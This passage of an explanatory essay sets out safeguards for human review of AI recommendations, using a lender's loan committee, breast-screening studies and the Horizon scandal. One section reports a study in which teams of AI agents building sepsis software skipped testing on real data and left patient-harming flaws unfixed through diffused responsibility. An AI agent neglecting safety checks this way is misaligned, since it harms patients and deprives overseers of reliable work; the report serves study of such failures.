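Here z reverses the bell-curve function Φ from the earlier formulas, so z(84%) is about 1.

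| | Errors caught | Correct recommendations rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| June, if members are more reluctant to object | 60% | 3% | 2.1 |
| June, if members tell good from bad less well | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |

If sensitivity has stayed at 2.1, members can still recognise a bad recommendation but want stronger evidence before they object. A fall to 1.5 means they have lost skill or attention. To find out which, the lender can have members judge some past applications without the model. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance separately with and without AI. Members who do as well as before alone but miss errors with the model are probably checking less carefully, while a decline in both suggests fading skill, provided the files are equally difficult.

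The same unaided judgments can show whether members' beliefs are shifting. If their errors increasingly resemble the model's, such as refusing new businesses that went on to repay, they may be learning its bias. A change in the economy could produce the same pattern, so it would help to compare the members with officers who don't use the model.

To detect changes in the system, the lender can run the same old files through the model every month. Different answers would reveal an update, even an unannounced one. But a chatbot's answers also vary by chance, so the lender would need to run each file several times. This test can't detect changes in the applicants. For that, the lender has to wait for repayments and compare them with recent scores.

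## Safeguards an organisation can adopt

With monthly checks, the lender can detect a change in its committee or its model, but the checks don't help the committee decide what to do with the baker's file. For that, the committee needs a procedure that lets members object and takes little time when nobody does. The procedure below combines parts that hospitals and researchers have mostly tried separately, and the whole sequence appears to be untested.

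### One application, step by step

1. Each of the three members reads the baker's file without the model's recommendation and writes down a decision, a level of confidence and the main reason. One writes "approve, 70%, the court judgment looks odd". Another writes "approve, 85%, contract with eleven schools". The third writes "refuse, 60%, thin reserves".
2. The software shows everyone these notes together with the model's recommendation to refuse.
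3. Because two members disagree with the model, the software opens a log entry. It lists the reasons on each side and the evidence that would settle the matter, which here is an extract from the court register and a copy of the contract.
4. A named person who gave no first view, such as the lender's credit manager, has two working days to get that evidence and decide. The manager learns that the judgment belongs to another business, corrects the record, runs the model again, and writes down the decision and the reason for it.
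5. A year later, the lender compares the members' first views, the model's recommendation and the final decision with what the baker repaid.

If the members and the model all agree, the decision goes ahead at once unless the software picks the file for a random audit.

Some of these safeguards have much better evidence behind them than others.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | Tested, with mixed effects on accuracy |
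| Sending disagreements to another person | Tested on a large scale in breast screening |
| Auditing cases in which everyone agreed | A related check tested in breast screening |
| Testing people and AI together before use | Tested as a way to find problems, not as a way to prevent harm |
| Making one person responsible for safety | Tested on teams of AI agents, not on people |
| Controlling vendor updates | Studies show the problem, but the remedy is only recommended |
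| Protecting dissenters, time to object, records of sources, a power to stop | Recommended only |

### Twenty-eight disagreements and six shared errors

In the earlier 100-case example, the loan officer and the AI disagreed about 28 applications. If a third reviewer decides only those 28, people read 128 files, compared with 200 if a second person read everything. As calculated earlier, a reviewer who picks the right side in 75% of the disagreements brings the score to 87.

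The reviewer never sees the six applications that the officer and the AI both got wrong, partly because the answers are yes or no, so two wrong answers always match. If the officer and the AI were deciding how much to lend, they might be wrong by different amounts, and some of the six would show up as disagreements.

Random audits can find these errors, but slowly, so they are a poor way to correct a mistake in a particular applicant's file. If the lender reopens one in ten of the 72 agreed files, it will find fewer than one of the six errors on average. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have to reopen 28 files, as many as the reviewer already handles.

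The one-in-ten audit is more useful for finding patterns. After 1,000 applications, it would have covered 72 agreed files and found about six errors. The lender could then estimate that about 8% of agreed decisions are wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 4% to 17%. If three of the six errors involved court records, the lender would know to look there next.

These figures depend on the auditor looking outside the file, for example by checking the register or phoning the applicant. Rereading the file would not expose an error like the wrong court judgment.

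*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check at a Scottish breast-screening service, where an AI system examined the mammograms of 10,889 women alongside the usual two human readers. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the normal process had cleared. People reviewed those scans, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. Most of the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less. Arbiters, who are further readers brought in to settle a disagreement, had already cleared the scans for four of the 11 cancers.

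This audit was efficient because the AI chose which scans to reopen. It could do that because it wasn't one of the two readers who had agreed. At the lender, the AI is one of the two reviewers whose agreement would be audited. A second model could choose the files instead, but it might make the same mistakes as the first, so some files should still be chosen at random.

### Who decides after a disagreement

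The evidence for the first step of the procedure is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of combining doctors' judgments with an AI system's in four medical experiments. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

| Arrangement | Knee MRI | Heart tracings (ECG) | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
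| People alone | 76 | 54 | 79 | 77 |
| AI alone | 80 | 70 | 78 | 82 |
| Person sees the AI's answer at once | 84 | 82 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Person answers first, sees the AI's answer, then decides | 77 | 66 | 88 | 80 |
| A second person decides when the first disagrees with the AI (simulated) | 87 | 63 | 89 | 85 |

In both experiments that compared the two orders, people did worse when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The 14 radiologists reading knee scans improved only from 76% to 77% after seeing the AI's answer, so they probably stuck to their first answers even when the AI could have corrected them. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's experiment also rejected more good advice when they had answered first.

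The last row describes a different use of the first answer. Cabitza and colleagues simulated it from answers they had already collected. They picked one participant's unaided answer at random and kept it if the AI agreed. If the AI disagreed, they used another randomly chosen participant's unaided answer instead. Neither participant had seen the AI's answer when they answered. This arrangement had the highest accuracy in three of the four experiments, although its one-point lead on X-rays was not statistically significant.

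It failed on the heart tracings, and the arithmetic explains why. If people are right with probability H and the AI with probability A, and their errors are independent, then

accuracy = HA + H(1 − H)A + H²(1 − A)

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the AI is right and the second person sides with it, and where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them. With H = 0.54 and A = 0.70, the result is 64%, worse than the AI alone, because each person is right barely half the time. For the lender, with H = 0.75 and A = 0.85, the formula gives 88%. The example's 87 is slightly lower because the officer and the AI share more errors than they would if their errors were independent.

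These results support keeping the written first view but having someone else make the decision. The first view exposes the disagreement, and the person who resolves it has no earlier answer to defend. The credit manager in the procedure therefore gives no first view. However, a simulation can't show how a real reviewer would behave after learning that a file is disputed. The manager also reads both sides' reasons, which the simulated second person never saw. If the manager wrote down an independent answer before opening the log, the procedure would be closer to the simulation.

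### Double reading and arbitration

In breast screening, the European standard is for two people to read each mammogram and a third to arbitrate if they disagree, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Breast screening has far more experience with this kind of procedure than any lender.

A second reader finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screens in which the second radiologist could not see the first one's decision. The second reading raised cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 women, and false alarms from 23.4 to 28.7. Arbitration removes some of those false alarms. Robinson and Johnston, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), reviewed 815 disagreements at one screening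 unit. The arbiters recalled 312 women, 40 of whom had cancer, and did not recall the other 503.

The second reader adds less if they can see the first reader's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the first decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. A second reader who copies a recall also prevents arbitration, because there is no disagreement to settle. But the centres that hid the first decision may have differed in other ways, since even their first readers, who had nothing to copy, recalled fewer women.

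*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI system replaces the second reader. The study used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, and 22 experienced readers worked in pairs to arbitrate. The final decisions were about as accurate as with two human readers. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. Total reading time there still fell by an estimated 36%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. An organisation that plans only for the reading time it saves could overload the people who arbitrate.

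The arbiters were good at rejecting the AI's false alarms. They overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 recalls of women without cancer, but also 93 of its recalls of women with cancer. These counts are hard to compare because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary appointment. Doctors had found most of those 93 cancers only later, between screening rounds or at the next one. The first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between rounds, but only 8.8% were still flagged after arbitration. Arbitration therefore removed most of the AI's potential to find cancers earlier.

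The arbiters often had a reason to be unconvinced. In 36 of the 84 wrongly overruled cases with a known cancer location, the AI had marked entirely the wrong place, so the arbiter had nothing there to confirm a warning that was correct. A committee member who rightly doubts the baker's refusal could be overruled in the same way if they can only say that something seems off. This is why the log includes a question about what evidence would settle the matter.

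The large Swedish trial mentioned earlier tested another way to divide the work. Its AI sent higher-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard double reading, and that both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The trial supports giving riskier cases more human attention, but it did not test whether radiologists should record their own view before seeing the AI's.

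### Testing people and AI together

Before buying the model, the lender can test how its staff perform with it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary by researchers who developed Joint Activity Testing, describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. The participants rated how worried they were about ten past intensive-care patients, with and without an AI system's predictions. They performed well if they were more worried about the patients who later needed emergency care than about the others.

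Performance was 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% would mean that the ratings no longer distinguished the two groups, so at 120% participants were more worried about the wrong patients. They had handled some of these cases easily without AI. Testing the nurses and the software separately would not have revealed the problem.

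The researchers recommend reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails, because an average can hide rare but severe failures. They also warn against relying on patches, since no test will find every fault. They prefer to help staff recognise unexpected faults and recover from them. The lender could run a small evaluation with 30 past applications: ten the model judged well, ten borderline ones and ten it got badly wrong. Officers would judge half of each group with the recommendation and half without.

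Such tests are slow and expensive and need specialist planning. The researchers say organisations have used the results to decide whether to accept, reject or keep investing in a product, but give no evidence on whether those organisations made fewer mistakes afterwards. The figures also describe extremes rather than everyday use.

### Giving one person responsibility

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines teams made up entirely of AI agents. In one task, a manager agent and eight programming agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible. With the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower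 than the share caught by software that a single agent built.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety, or telling agents to report concerns to the manager. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the authority to change anyone's work, worked better, although it helped some models more than others. The most reliable remedy was to combine a safety lead with a written statement of the safety requirements.

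Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained less of it in a second task, building a news recommender. The safety lead did not remove the conflict between the two goals, because catching more sepsis cases means treating more patients and spending more money.

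There is some reason to expect the same of people, because the idea came from research on them. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people were less likely to help in an emergency if they believed others were also listening to it. At the lender, a clerk might assume that the software matched the court record correctly, the software's maker might assume that a clerk would check the match, and the committee might assume that both had checked it.

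But the experiment included no people. A human safety lead can be tired, overworked or afraid of a superior, and colleagues may relax once safety is somebody else's job. The agent in the experiment could also rewrite any file, while an employee might have the title but no power to change a decision. The study therefore gives the lender a reason to try naming one person as safety lead, but no estimate of how much it would help.

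### The Horizon scandal

The history of Horizon, a non-AI accounting system used in British post offices, shows how much damage a computer's record can do when people cannot effectively challenge it. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing from branch accounts. According to BCS (2025), the professional body for computing, more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran local branches, were wrongfully prosecuted between 1999 and 2015.

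The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that in every UK prosecution based on Horizon data, the Post Office or another prosecutor stated or implied that the data was "wholly reliable". Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held many thousands responsible for losses that did not exist. Yet RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* reports that senior staff knew the original version could make errors. In *We apologise unreservedly*, Post Office chair Nigel Railton admits that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters".

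Subpostmasters had little evidence with which to challenge Horizon's records. The law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, held most of that evidence. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with the system. In 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

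Treating each dispute separately also hid the pattern. Suppose a network of branches normally has 20 unexplained shortfalls a year, and the number rises to 100 after it adopts a new accounting system. The system probably caused most of those shortfalls, even if each one looks like theft or carelessness. Someone at the lender should be able to search the log for patterns like this, such as a run of complaints about court records.

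A log and a named reviewer might not have been enough at the Post Office, because a manager committed to defending Horizon could have rejected every complaint. Some disputes need to go to someone who doesn't depend on the system's reputation. The lender could let an outside auditor read the log, and could give the baker's representative the records needed to test the decision.

### Protection for people who object

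The subpostmasters who reported a shortfall could have to make up the money themselves. A committee member risks less, but may still worry about annoying the manager who writes their appraisal. The *NAVIGATE-AI Nursing Framework* recommends clear procedures for nurses to report faults, override wrong recommendations and raise concerns without fear for their careers. This advice is based on a literature review and expert opinion, not on a comparison of hospitals with and without such procedures.

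The lender could protect members who object by giving the credit manager who resolves disputes no say in members' pay, and by never counting an honest objection against someone, even if it turns out to be wrong. It can still use the log to see whose objections are usually right, and offer training to those whose objections are not. An anonymous channel is not enough by itself, since the juniors in the South Korean experiment felt less safe when an AI passed on their objections.

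Objectors also need time, so any one member should be able to delay a refusal until the evidence arrives, without first having to prove that the refusal is wrong. A forced pause on every file would be less useful, since extra time did little to help people reject a chatbot's wrong answers. The two days in the procedure are for getting the register extract, and files nobody has questions about do not need them.

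### Updates, records and a power to stop

The earlier example of an update that fixed old mistakes but introduced new ones resembles a real case. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of the same commercial system on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. But of the 200 cancers that appeared between screening rounds, 24 lost the highest score with the newer version and 23 gained it.

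Changes to the equipment that produces the images may also affect an AI system. De Vries and colleagues therefore paused hardware and software changes to the mammography machines during their study. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found wide variation in settings and software versions across 498 British machines, but it did not measure the effect on any AI system.

To gain some control over updates, the lender can use its contract to require the vendor to announce each one in advance and keep the old version available. The lender would run both versions on the same past applications and show the committee the ones where the recommendation changed. If a new version improved the overall score but started recommending against loans to bakers, the committee would know before another baker applied.

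Records make these comparisons possible. For each decision, the lender needs to record the model version, the documents it processed, the source and date of each input, the members' first views and the final reason. The source is especially useful to someone challenging a recommendation. If the record showed that the software had matched the court judgment by name rather than company number, the member who found the judgment odd would know what to check. *NAIL-G*, a framework for nurses, suggests counting how many AI recommendations staff independently verify and how many near misses they report. These measures are reasonable, but the framework does not test whether they reduce errors.

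The lender should also decide in advance who can stop the model. A member could hold one file, the credit manager could suspend the model for one type of application, and a senior risk officer could switch it off. None of them should need permission from a department whose targets depend on the model.

A numerical trigger would make the power easier to use. If an audit of 72 agreed files normally finds about six errors, it would find 12 or more by chance less than 2% of the time. The lender could therefore suspend automatic approval of agreed decisions and investigate whenever an audit finds 12 or more errors. The lender also needs officers who can still judge applications without the model, because otherwise it would have to stop processing loans when it switched the model off.

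An organisation can adopt such rules before the law requires them. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* describes a Romanian hospital that treated its patient-warning software as high-risk under its own written procedure, although the AI Act's duties did not yet apply.

### Delay, ritual and blame

At 20 minutes each, reviewing the 28 disputed applications in every hundred takes more than nine hours. If any one of three members can call for a second look, as in the earlier example of committee voting rules, the reviewer needs 11 hours for about 33 files. The baker may also lose a discount on the oven while waiting. The extra work and delay are reasonable for a £60,000 loan, but probably not for a £200 overdraft, where the lender could act at once and rely on audits and an easy appeal. A doctor in an emergency can't wait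 two days either, and would have to act first and review the disagreement afterwards.

The procedure can also become a formality. Members may type "approve, 80%" on every file, or look at the model's answer before recording their own. A credit manager may sign whatever the model recommended, in which case the lender could get the same results without paying for a review. The log makes such habits visible, and planted errors can show whether the people signing have read the files.

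Requiring a human signature can also put blame on someone with little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Ben Green describes the same danger in his criticism of human oversight in government.

Naming one person to resolve disagreements could make this worse. Even if the credit manager picks the right side in 75% of the 28 disputes per hundred applications, seven wrong decisions will carry the manager's name. Another six decisions will be wrong without reaching the manager. The NAVIGATE-AI framework recommends that nurses should not be solely accountable for the limitations of an AI system, and a lender could apply the same principle. The manager would answer for checking the evidence and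 giving honest reasons. The executives would answer for the overall error rate, because they chose the model, set the 80% minimum and decided the workload. They would also answer for errors that result from giving the manager 40 disputed files a day and no access to the court register.
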